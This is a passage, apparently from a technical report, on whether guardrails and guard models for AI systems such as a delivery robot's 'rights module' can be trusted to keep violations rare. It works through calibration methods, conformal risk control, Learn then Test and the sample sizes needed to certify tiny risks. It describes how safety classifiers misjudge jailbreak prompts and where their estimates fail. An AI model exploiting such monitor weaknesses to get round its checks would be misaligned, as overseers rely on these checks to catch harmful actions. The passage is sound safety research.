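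*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on public datasets. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for users' requests and 11.4% for chatbots' answers. Several models gave most of their verdicts with 90 to 100% confidence. Their calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the answers. The error of one guard model, WildGuard, ranged from 9% to 37% across ten chatbots.

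Calibration was often poor on jailbreak prompts, which are requests disguised to get past a chatbot's safeguards. WildGuard classified most of them correctly, scoring 92.8% on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, but its calibration error was 34.9%. A high classification score therefore does not show that a model's probabilities are reliable.

Liu and colleagues also tested guard models from the Llama-Guard family on blank answers. Llama-Guard3 gave a blank answer a 63% chance of being safe after a harmless request but only a 16% chance after a harmful one. A rights module might make the same mistake and base its estimate on how sensitive a plan's setting sounds. It could then overestimate the risk of walking past a hospital and underestimate the risk of filming in an ordinary street.

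Newer guard models can still be poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 8.75% for its own model, the lowest in its comparison. Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate classifiers, made more errors than that model with over 90% confidence. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a calibration error of only 4.3% for a guard model that outputs a label directly. But for a model that reasons before answering, 99.8% of scores were practically 0 or 1, so adjusting the threshold would have almost no effect.

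A guard model with low calibration error can still miss most harmful texts. Of the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error but missed 54% of the harmful texts. ShieldGemma, a specialised guard model, missed 50%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. About half the texts in Hu's test were harmful, a far higher share than among a delivery robot's plans.

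A threshold may also stop working in a new setting. *UniGuard* (2026) chose a confidence threshold on development data and applied it to new kinds of input, including the behaviour of AI agents. A guard model without calibration training then accepted far fewer cases, because its confidence was not comparable across settings.

### Correcting the estimates afterwards

Developers can correct a model's probabilities without retraining it. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) lists Platt scaling and isotonic regression among the classic methods for doing this. Temperature scaling, which Xu and colleagues applied to predicted court rulings, is a simpler version of Platt scaling that divides the log-odds of every estimate by one number, the temperature T. Developers choose the T that gives the highest probability to the known outcomes of plans the model was not trained on.

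Suppose a module gives 1,000 plans a risk estimate of 0.1, and 250 of them lead to violations. It gives another 1,000 plans an estimate of 0.9, and 750 lead to violations. The best temperature is 2, which halves the log-odds. This is the same as taking the square root of the odds, so odds of 1/9 become 1/3, and the estimate of 0.1 becomes 0.25. Likewise, 0.9 becomes 0.75. The calibration error falls from 0.15 to zero.

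Suppose the set also contains 20 plans with an estimate of 0.001, none of which led to a violation. Adding them changes the best temperature only from 2 to about 1.99, because the other 2,000 plans largely determine the fit. The correction raises the estimate for these 20 plans from 0.001 to 0.030. If their true risk was 0.001, the new estimate is 30 times too high. Their true risk could also have been 0.1, since 20 plans with that risk would all avoid a violation 12% of the time, and the new estimate would then be about three times too low. In both cases, the average calibration error across the whole set stays below 0.002.

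Platt scaling adds a second adjustable number:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

Here a has the same effect as 1/T, and b shifts every estimate up or down, which helps if the module consistently overestimates or underestimates the risk. The many plans with moderate estimates still determine both a and b, and the formula extends the same straight line to the rare plans with tiny estimates.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the risk never falls as the estimate rises, so the relationship need not be a straight line. It sorts the plans into groups by estimate and merges any group that has a higher violation rate than the next one up, repeating this until the rates never fall. For example, if four groups of equal size have rates of 0, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.08, the middle two merge into one with a rate of 0.02.

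This method can estimate a risk as exactly zero. If none of the 2,000 plans with the lowest estimates led to a violation, the method assigns zero to all of them and to similar plans in future. A guardrail would approve those plans however low its threshold. Yet if each plan's true risk were 0.001, there would be a 14% chance of seeing no violation in 2,000 plans.

Experiments confirm that these corrections can improve average calibration. Hu found that dividing each model's log-odds by a single temperature, between 2.7 and 9.0, reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The models still missed the same harmful texts, because this division never moves an estimate across 0.5.

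Hu fitted and tested each temperature on different halves of the same collection. Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on one dataset and tested on others, where the gains were much smaller. For the original Llama-Guard, the average error on users' requests fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. For MD-Judge, the error on chatbots' answers rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. A developer who fitted a temperature on court cases and applied it to deliveries would also risk a small improvement or a larger error.

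### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest Bayesian methods as a way to achieve calibration. Training normally gives a neural network a single set of weights, the numbers that determine its output. A Bayesian neural network instead assigns probabilities to many possible sets based on the data and averages their predictions accordingly. If several sets fit the past rulings equally well but give different predictions for a new plan, the average reflects those differences.

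For large networks, the exact calculation is infeasible, so researchers approximate it. They may train several networks separately (an ensemble) or make small random changes to the weights of one network. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) describes TokUR, a 2026 method that makes small random changes to a language model's weights to estimate how uncertain the model is about each word.

If an ensemble has k members, the average of their risk estimates is at least 1/k times the highest one. With five members, the average can be at or below 0.001 only if no member's estimate exceeds 0.005. One high estimate can therefore be enough to block a plan, even when the others are very small. For example, if four members report 0.0001 and the fifth reports 0.2, the average is about 0.04, and the guardrail blocks the plan.

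Averaging several models' estimates cannot remove an error that they all share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three language models all overestimated how likely events were. If the members of a rights module learned from the same rulings, they could likewise all underestimate a risk. More encouragingly, in *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the averaged forecasts of seven model versions roughly matched how often football matches ended in a home win, a draw or an away win. Those outcomes are all common, so the result does not show how well ensembles estimate risks of 0.001.

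Lee and colleagues tested whether language models revise their estimates as Bayes' rule requires. They revealed a true fact about a simulated world and asked the models to forecast again. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than 0.05, the models revised in the right direction 86 to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the revision so badly that their forecasts were no better on average than before. So a language model that talks about updating on evidence may still not be as well calibrated as a Bayesian calculation. Bajgar and Horenovsky's suggestion remains plausible, but these experiments don't show that approximate Bayesian methods can give reliable estimates near 0.001.

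### Predicting the results of their own actions

Lee and colleagues tested whether models can predict the effect of an intervention, which is closer to forecasting the consequences of one's own plan than forecasting an election is. They asked how many of the 5,000 people in a simulated epidemic would become infected if a given share received a vaccine. All 23 models in the comparison did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine, so their forecasts captured its general effect. But even without the vaccine, only seven of 24 models predicted the epidemic better than standard equations applied to the same report.

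In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open mathematical problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, estimate that chance for each, and then try to solve them. They removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The table gives the results as chances of failure.

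| Estimated chance of success | Problems | Average estimated chance of failure | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The model predicted that it would fail on 38% of the problems, but it failed on 90%. Its estimates were still informative. Given one problem it later solved and one it did not, it rated the solved one as more likely to succeed 71% of the time. It often treated a promising first step as a complete proof. Failing to prove a theorem does not violate anyone's rights, and newer models may estimate their own success more accurately. But a robot that overestimated its chance of keeping the cameras away from the windows by as much would seriously underestimate the risk of filming someone.

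Younesi built a separate program to check the actions of a small AI agent that manages calendars, emails and files. Before each action, the program estimates the probability that the action is wrong, based on how confident the agent is, whether repeated attempts agree, and whether the action would change or delete anything. It sends doubtful actions to a larger model. In a test with 52 tasks, wrong actions with potentially serious effects fell from eight to two. Younesi notes that the calibration is purely empirical, with no bound on the error.

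Tests with 40 or even 1,507 tasks are too small to establish that small risk estimates are accurate. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models estimated success rates on cybersecurity tasks. When each actual rate came from only 40 tasks, even a perfectly calibrated model could have shown an error of about four percentage points by chance. With 1,507 tasks, chance could explain only 0.6 points, so the models' errors of 2.1 to 4.5 points could be distinguished from chance. But an error of 0.6 points is still six times a risk threshold of 0.001, which is 0.1 percentage points.

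## What can be guaranteed from labelled examples alone?

A developer with enough plans whose outcomes are known can bound a guardrail's errors without knowing how the module inside it works, whether that module is a language model, an ensemble or a random number generator. The calculations require only that new plans are exchangeable with those in the calibration set, meaning that reordering all the plans would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. Statisticians call such guarantees distribution-free because they hold for any distribution of plans and outcomes.

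These methods need only a yes-or-no label for each plan, so they work for rights as well as for harm. But the guarantee applies to the labels, which may be wrong. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a program that flags likely errors in AI-written medical summaries. They calibrated it on labels from a language model and state their guarantees with respect to those labels. On one dataset, agreement between the model and clinicians on missing information was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.85 between two clinicians. If a law firm or a language model labelled plans for a rights module, the guarantee would likewise apply to the labeller's judgments, not the adjudicator's.

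### Replacing estimates with measured rates

Binning replaces the module's estimates with violation rates from the calibration set:

1. Sort the calibration plans by the module's estimate.
2. Cut the list into bins that contain equal numbers of plans.
3. Calculate the fraction of plans in each bin that led to violations.
4. For a new plan, find the bin that its estimate falls into and report that bin's fraction instead.

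For example, if the module gives a plan an estimate of 0.03, and 4 of the 1,000 calibration plans in that bin led to violations, the corrected estimate is 0.004.

The measured fraction can differ from the true rate by chance. Gupta and colleagues call a predictor (ε, α)-calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − α, its estimate q is within ε of the true violation rate E[V | q]. Their α corresponds to δ. With (0.1, 0.1)-calibration, the estimate for a new plan is within 0.1 of the true rate with at least 90% probability.

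Their analysis required splitting the calibration set. One part determined the boundaries of the bins and the other measured the rates. With ten bins, it took roughly 17,500 examples to guarantee (0.1, 0.1)-calibration. Gupta and Ramdas later proved that the split is unnecessary, because the plans between two boundaries behave like fresh, independent draws from that bin. With K bins and m plans in each, the error in every bin is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most

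ε = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2(m − 1)) ).

For ten bins and δ = 0.1, ln(2K/δ) is about 5.3, so an error of 0.1 requires m = 266, or 2,660 plans in total. This guarantee covers all ten bins at once, whereas the figure of 17,500 was for the bin of one randomly drawn plan. For that weaker guarantee, a slightly randomised version of the method needs only 1,510 plans. In an experiment on credit card defaults, 500 examples were enough.

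However, an error of 0.1 is useless for risks near 0.001. Reducing the error to 0.0005 would take about 106 million plans under the same formula. The formula is wasteful for rare violations because it allows for the large random variation of events that happen about half the time. Gupta and colleagues also give a bound that adapts to the variance v of the outcomes in a bin:

ε = √( 2v ln(3K/δ) / m ) + 3 ln(3K/δ) / m.

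If a bin contains 5,000 plans and 2 violations, v is about 0.0004. The adaptive bound on the error is 0.0044, compared with 0.023 from the simpler formula. But the bin's true violation rate could be as high as 0.0048, nearly five times a threshold of 0.001.

### Why smooth corrections have no such guarantee

Binning loses small differences between estimates that Platt scaling preserves, but Gupta and colleagues prove that some coarsening is necessary for a distribution-free guarantee whose error shrinks to zero with more data. A correction can have such a guarantee only if its output has at most countably many values, meaning values that one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Platt scaling and temperature scaling cannot have one, because they turn a continuous range of estimates into another continuous range. The theorem does not settle whether isotonic regression can, because that method merges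 many estimates into one value.

Suppose a module never gives two plans exactly the same estimate. In one possible world, every plan with an estimate near 0.5 has a 50% chance of violating a right. In another, the outcome depends on the later decimal places, so a plan with an estimate of 0.50312 always violates a right and one with 0.50313 never does. The developer cannot use the calibration set to tell these worlds apart, because it contains at most one plan for each estimate. In the second world, every estimate near 0.5 is wrong by about 0.5. No one-to-one correction of such a module can guarantee an error below 0.2 at 90% confidence, however much data the developer collects.

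The second world is contrived, and Platt scaling may work well in the real one. The theorem shows only that labelled examples cannot prove that it does without further assumptions. Computers round their estimates, so the number of possible values is finite, but it is far too large to collect several plans for each.

Binning avoids the problem by giving up detail. The lowest of ten equal bins contains a tenth of all plans, so plans with estimates of 0.00001 and 0.001 may get the same corrected estimate.

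### An exact bound for approved plans

A guardrail only has to separate approved plans from blocked ones, so the developer can treat all approved plans as a single bin. The developer fixes the threshold τ, applies the guardrail to a fresh calibration set, and counts the violations among the plans it approves. If the plans are independent draws, this count follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the highest true violation rate at which a count this low or lower would have a probability of at least δ.

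Suppose that 2 of 5,000 approved plans led to violations. For a one-sided bound at 95% confidence, the developer solves

(1 − p)^5000 + 5000 p (1 − p)^4999 + 12,497,500 p² (1 − p)^4998 = 0.05,

where the terms are the probabilities of no violations, one violation and two violations. The solution is p ≈ 0.00126, about three times the observed rate of 0.0004. The table gives the bound for other counts.

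| Violations in 5,000 approved plans | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Upper bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00060 | 0.00138 |
| 1 | 0.00095 | 0.00185 |
| 2 | 0.00126 | 0.00224 |
| 5 | 0.00210 | 0.00329 |

A regulator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001 would therefore accept one violation but not two. Vovk (2012) notes in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that several researchers have found this kind of check on held-out data surprisingly hard to beat. The check's bound of 0.00126 is about a quarter of the 0.0048 from binning, partly because the binning bound must hold for ten bins and limit errors in both directions.

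The bound is valid only if the developer fixes the sample size and the threshold in advance. A developer who keeps adding plans and stops as soon as the bound is low enough will produce false certificates at a rate above δ. Gupta and colleagues provide a bound that holds at every sample size simultaneously, so the developer may stop at any time. But for 2 violations in 5,000 plans, it gives an upper limit of about 0.007, more than five times the ordinary limit.

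### Choosing the threshold with conformal risk control

Developers often want to set the threshold from data. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, is one way to do this. It produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious.

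For a guardrail, the loss is 1 if it approves a plan that violates a right, and 0 otherwise. Let n be the number of calibration plans and L(τ) the number of violations among them that the guardrail would approve at threshold τ. From a list of candidates fixed in advance, the developer chooses the largest τ for which

(L(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If no candidate qualifies, the guardrail blocks everything. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the probability that the next plan both gets approved and violates a right is then at most α. The proof is short:

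1. Add the next plan to the calibration set, which makes n + 1 plans. Imagine someone who knows all their outcomes and picks the largest threshold at which at most a fraction α of them are approved violations. Call it τ*.
2. The developer doesn't know the new plan's outcome, but the "+ 1" in the rule counts it as an approved violation in advance. The developer's threshold is therefore never higher than τ*.
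3. The order of the plans does not affect τ*. Because the plans are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. The probability that it is one of the approved violations at τ* is therefore at most α.
4. Lowering the threshold from τ* to the developer's choice can only reduce the number of approved violations, so the limit still holds.

Because of the "+ 1", a small α requires many labelled examples. Even if the calibration set contains no violations, the rule requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ α. With α = 0.0001, the guardrail cannot approve any plans until the developer has labelled 9,999.

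### A share of all plans, not of approved plans

Conformal risk control limits approved violations as a share of all the plans that the system proposes. People affected by the robot would probably care more about the share of approved plans that violate a right. If a is the fraction of plans that the guardrail approves, then

P(V = 1 | approved) = P(V = 1 and approved) / a ≤ α/a.

With α = 0.01, the limits are as follows.

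| Share of plans approved | Highest violation rate among approved plans |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% |

With α = 0.01, a guardrail that approves one plan in ten can therefore meet the guarantee even if 10% of the plans it approves violate a right. The guarantee also requires nothing of the guardrail unless α is below the base rate of violations. If only one in a thousand everyday plans violates a right, a guardrail that approves every plan satisfies α = 0.01, and so does one that approves only the plans that violate a right.

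The joint rate suits a yearly limit on expected violations. If a robot proposes 10,000 plans a year and α is 0.000001, the expected number of violations is at most 0.01. But this bound grows with the number of proposals. With the same α, a robot that considers 100 plans for every delivery, most of them obviously unacceptable, could cause up to 100 times as many violations per delivery as one that considers a single plan.

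*NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) turns a written instruction for a vehicle into a control program. It uses a language model to translate the instruction into formal logic several times, then builds a program that satisfies all of the most frequent translations. If it cannot build one, it abstains. Conformal risk control determines how many translations to combine. Bayat and Jungers note that this bounds only the joint probability that the system issues a program and the program violates the instruction, so they also measure how often it issues one. A rights module could combine several readings of a right in the same way and approve only plans that respect them all.

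### A test on phone-operating agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to AI agents that operate mobile phones. Before every tap, swipe or text entry, a model called the Guardian estimates the risk of harm. If the estimate is above the calibrated threshold, a second model decides whether to abort, ask the user to confirm or have the agent reconsider. The harms include disclosing private messages and sharing the user's location, and some could also violate the right to private life.

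Feng and colleagues write that α = 0.01 ensures that on average at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But their formula divides the number of harmful actions executed by the number of all actions proposed. If the Guardian approved half the proposed actions, up to 2% of the executed ones could be harmful.

CORA was tested on 150 tasks designed to expose harmful behaviour. The table compares it with AutoGLM, an ordinary phone agent, and with AutoGLM supervised by a language model that had no special training or calibration. All values are percentages.

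| Measure | AutoGLM | AutoGLM with a language model as critic | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 3.6 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Goal achievement | 44 | 46 | 80 |
| Correct interventions (combined score) | 40 | 44 | 85 |
| Unnecessary interventions | 1.6 | 3.9 | 19.2 |

CORA was much better at recognising when to intervene, but its harm rate was no lower than the unsupervised agent's. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent can easily achieve a low harm rate by doing little, and cite GPT-5, which had a rate of 0.4% but achieved only 38% of its goals. On 150 harmless tasks, CORA intervened unnecessarily 0.4% of the time. On another benchmark, MobileRisk, it detected 76% of the unsafe cases but flagged 54% of the safe ones.

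These tests provide little evidence about whether the guarantee works, because Feng and colleagues wrote the 150 tasks independently of the calibration data, so the two sets are not exchangeable. In a separate test with 1,075 actions and a target of 0.05, the calibrated threshold stayed well within the limit. A calibration set of that size could not support an α below 1/1,076, or about 0.0009, even if it contained no harmful actions.

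### Guarantees on average and with high confidence

The probability in conformal risk control is taken over the random choice of the calibration set as well as the next plan, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) emphasises. Some calibration sets can therefore produce a threshold that is too high, as long as others produce thresholds low enough to compensate. With 9,999 calibration plans and α = 0.0001, the rule allows no approved violations in the calibration set. If the candidate thresholds are closely spaced and the base rate is 0.001, the true joint rate will average about 0.0001 across calibrations, but it will exceed 0.0001 in about 37% of them and 0.0003 in about 5%.

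Experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues show this variation. In one, the loss was the fraction of a tumour's pixels that a program missed on a medical image, and the target was 0.1. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 0.0987 with a standard deviation of 0.0114, so the loss probably exceeded the target in many of the splits.

An average guarantee is convenient for judging the next plan, because it already includes the chance of an unlucky calibration. With a bound at 95% confidence, one has to add 0.05 for the chance that the bound is false. But a manufacturer who calibrates once and installs the same threshold in a million robots relies on a single calibration sample. If that sample is unlucky, the threshold is too high in every robot. A regulator would therefore want a limit that holds with high confidence for that particular threshold, preferably a limit on the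 violation rate among approved plans.

Conformal risk control cannot easily provide a limit on that rate, because the rate can move up or down as the threshold rises. One can restate the requirement that it be at most p as

E[ (V − p) · 1(q ≤ τ) ] ≤ 0,

where each approved violation adds 1 − p and each approved harmless plan subtracts p. Raising the threshold can now lower the loss, which breaks the fourth step of the proof. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the true loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. Their remedy is to replace each plan's loss at a given threshold by its highest value at that threshold or any stricter one. A harmless plan has a loss of 0 at a threshold strict enough to block it, so it no longer subtracts anything. The "+ 1" then makes the condition impossible to meet, and the guardrail blocks everything. *Conformal Risk Control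 under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes an alternative that adjusts only the average loss. This avoids the worst case for each plan, but the guarantee then holds only in the limit of unlimited data.

### Testing many thresholds

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) solves both problems with a hypothesis test for each candidate threshold. The developer assumes that a threshold is unsafe, meaning that the violation rate among plans approved at that threshold is above p. The developer certifies the threshold only if the calibration set would be very unlikely to contain so few violations at a rate of p. All the certified thresholds are then safe, with confidence 1 − δ.

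Testing more candidate thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by chance. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of candidates. In a second method, fixed sequence testing, the developer orders the candidates before looking at the outcomes, usually from the strictest to the most permissive, then tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first failure. A mistake can happen only if the first unsafe threshold in the list passes, and the probability of that is at most δ.

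The following invented results show how this works for p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05.

| Threshold τ | Approved calibration plans | Violations | Probability of so few violations if the true rate is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4,000 | 0 | 0.018 |
| 0.0002 | 6,000 | 1 | 0.017 |
| 0.0005 | 9,000 | 3 | 0.021 |
| 0.001 | 12,000 | 8 | 0.155 |
| 0.002 | 20,000 | 10 | 0.011 |

Fixed sequence testing certifies the thresholds up to 0.0005 and stops at 0.001, so it never tests 0.002, which would have passed. The Bonferroni correction requires a probability of at most 0.01 and certifies none of the thresholds. With the threshold at 0.0005, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most one in a thousand approved plans violates a right. This guarantee holds even though the module's estimates are not reliable enough for the developer to set τ equal to the permitted rate.

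Bedi and colleagues used both kinds of guarantee in their medical program, with a target of 15%. They used conformal risk control to catch unsupported statements, and on average 5.7 to 12.8% of summaries, depending on the dataset, still contained one that the program had not flagged. For important omissions, they used Learn then Test at 95% confidence. The program missed an average of 2.0 to 10.4% of these omissions, further below the target because the method leaves a margin for chance variation. Because of this caution, the program flagged 62 to 72% of the sentences in the original documents for clinicians to review on three of the five datasets.

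They also warn against calibrating one filter and then adding another without recalibrating. In their program, a second filter can hide omissions that the first would have shown to a clinician. In a guardrail, a second filter that blocks additional plans could not increase the number of approved violations, but it could increase the share of approved plans that are violations. For example, if 5 of 10,000 approved plans violate a right, the rate is 0.0005. If a new check then blocks 8,000 of the harmless plans, the rate among the remaining 2,000 is 0.0025. A certificate that the robot's rate is at most 0.001 would then be false, even though the robot is no more dangerous than before.

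### No guarantee for each plan

All these guarantees, like calibration over all plans, are averages over many plans, so the risk for a few people can be high even when the guarantee holds. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right 95% of the time overall but never for patients under 25. A resident would want a limit on the risk of the particular crossing outside their window.

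Labelled examples alone cannot provide a useful guarantee for every individual plan. A plan whose exact description has never occurred before may be harmless, or plans with that description may always violate a right. The calibration set contains no such plan, so the guardrail cannot distinguish the two cases. To keep the joint risk of every individual plan at or below α, it must approve this plan with probability at most α if the plan is certain to violate a right, and therefore also if the plan is harmless. With α = 0.001, it could approve at most one such plan in a thousand, and choosing that plan at random would work just as well.

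Vovk proves a general version of this result, building on work by Lei and Wasserman. His version applies to almost every plan whose exact description has zero probability of recurring. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the average outcome given a full description. When the outcome is whether a plan violates a right, that average is the plan's risk.

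Barber and colleagues ask whether a weaker guarantee is possible, one that covers every group making up at least a fraction g of all cases. An easy way to achieve this is to keep approved violations to at most αg of all plans. They then make up at most α of any such group, even if they all fall within it. To guarantee a joint rate of at most 0.001 in every group that contains at least 1% of plans, the guardrail needs an overall rate of at most 0.00001, for which conformal risk control would require 99,999 calibration plans. Barber and colleagues prove that, for predictions of numerical outcomes, no method can do essentially better than this. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) likewise describes such guarantees as a trivial consequence of the unconditional ones.

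### What separate calibration for groups achieves

The difficulty comes from demanding protection for every conceivable group. Vovk shows that if the developer names a few groups in advance, calibrating each one separately gives a valid guarantee within each. A delivery robot could have one threshold for courtyards where people sleep rough and another for all other courtyards. But each group needs its own calibration set. With ten groups and α = 0.0001, the developer has to label at least 99,990 plans before the guardrail can approve plans in all ten.

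The groups can also depend on the outcome. If the developer calibrates only on plans that violated a right, the guarantee limits the share of violations that the guardrail misses. For a limit of 1%, 99 known violations are enough, provided that the threshold is below the estimates of all 99. If the base rate is 0.001, the joint rate is then at most 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. This saves little labelling if the violations have to be found among everyday plans. At that base rate, a developer would have to label about 99,000 plans to find 99 violations, while guaranteeing the same joint rate without grouping by outcome takes 99,999 examples. Court cases would supply violations much faster, but they are not exchangeable with the violations that a delivery robot might commit.

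Groups may overlap, since a crossing might affect children, take place at night and involve a camera. Barber and colleagues calibrate every group and use the most cautious result among the groups that contain the new case. How well this works depends on the complexity of the collection of groups, which they measure by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. If d numbers describe each plan, and each group consists of all plans within some distance of a central one, the VC dimension is d + 1.

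Barber and colleagues prove that, with n calibration plans, such guarantees are again no better than the easy method if the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, even for these groups of similar plans. If a language model describes each plan with 4,096 numbers, the VC dimension is 4,097, so a guarantee based on 2,047 or fewer calibration plans would be no better than the easy method. If the dimension is small compared with gn/(log n)², the predictions are almost as precise as if the developer had known each group's error rates in advance. A resident could have a guarantee that covers crossings similar to the one outside their window, as long as the description uses few numbers and similar crossings are common.

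Stronger guarantees require assumptions about how outcomes depend on a plan's description. For example, if similar plans have similar risks, outcomes from one courtyard are evidence about the next. Vovk mentions that McCullagh and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for individual cases by assuming a linear relationship with normally distributed errors.

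## How many examples does it take to certify a very small risk?

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one approved plan in a million violates a right, a developer needs about three million approved plans in a row without a violation. If the true violation rate is p and the plans are independent, the chance that none of n plans leads to a violation is (1 − p)^n. A developer who wants to issue a false certificate with probability at most δ needs

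(1 − p)^n ≤ δ, which for small p means that n must be at least about ln(1/δ)/p.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound for a record without violations.

| Violation rate to rule out | Plans at 95% confidence | Plans at 99.9% confidence | Plans at 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,900 | 13,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 69,000 | 138,000 |
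| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 6.9 million | 13.8 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 6.9 billion | 13.8 billion |

The last column matters because the risk of the next plan can be as high as p + δ. Making δ 50,000 times smaller, from 0.05 to one in a million, takes only 4.6 times as many plans, whereas the same reduction in p takes 50,000 times as many.

Suppose a robot carries out 10,000 plans a year, and the chance of any violation in that year must be at most 1%. With δ = 0.005, the limit per plan is about one in two million. Certifying that limit takes 10.6 million plans without a violation, which would take one robot 1,060 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots could collect them in about a year. But if the 1% applies to the whole fleet, the limit per plan must be 1,000 times smaller, and the fleet also needs 1,060 years.

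The test also puts people at risk. A robot whose true violation rate is exactly the limit p commits ln(1/δ) violations on average during the test, which is three at 95% confidence and 14 at 99.9999%. To pass reliably, a robot has to be much safer than the limit. For a 95% chance of completing three million plans without a violation, its true rate must be no higher than about one in 58 million.

### One violation, or a few wrong labels

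A single violation raises the number of plans needed to certify a violation rate of at most one in a million at 95% confidence from 3.0 million to 4.7 million, and a second raises it to 6.3 million. The developer has to choose the length of the test beforehand. Suppose a developer plans to test 3.0 million plans, sees one violation, and extends the test to 4.7 million, passing the guardrail if there are no more violations. A guardrail with a true rate of exactly one in a million then has two chances to pass, and it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the developer instead fixes the fault that caused the violation, the count strictly has to start again, because the earlier results came from a different version of the guardrail.

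Wrong labels do more damage. If a labeller wrongly marked 0.1% of harmless plans as violations, a perfect guardrail would seem to allow about 3,000 violations in three million plans, and its measured rate would stay near one in 1,000 however long the test lasted. Even in the test with 3,000 plans, a perfect guardrail would have only a 5% chance of finishing without a false alarm.

Subtracting the expected false alarms hardly helps. Even if the developer knew that the false alarm rate was exactly 0.1%, the number of false alarms in three million plans would typically vary by about 55, far more than the three violations the developer is looking for. Distinguishing a violation rate of one in a million from zero at 95% confidence would take about 2.7 billion plans.

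Reviewing the 3,000 flagged plans would remove the false alarms but not the missed violations. If the developer knows only that at most 0.1% of the labels are wrong, up to 3,000 of the three million plans labelled harmless could be violations. To show that the labeller missed fewer than one per million plans, the adjudicator would have to review about three million of them. At ten minutes each, that would take one lawyer 500,000 hours, or roughly 280 years of work.

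### The same limit in software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone proposed rights modules. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Software at that limit fails about once in ten billion hours. Observing one failure would take more than a million years on a single test computer, or 114 years on 10,000 computers.

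Testing faster than real time could help with systems that rarely receive inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that software that handles one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 16 days of testing. A delivery robot makes perhaps one plan an hour, so a simulator could run through years of plans quickly. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. For rights, the adjudicator does this checking, which takes ten minutes per plan.

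They also examine the shortcut of extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its faults. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would make the program reliable enough for the flight mission, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing.

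Another approach is to combine several separately written programs and multiply their failure rates, which assumes that the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli object that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. Two guardrails that each miss one violation in 1,000 present the same problem. Confirming that only one violation in a million gets past both would require testing them on about three million plans that violate a right.

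Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that Littlewood and Strigini had also acknowledged this limit in 1993. It also notes that one part of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for software with the strictest safety requirements, even though another part recognises that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

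*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

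### Adding evidence from before the test

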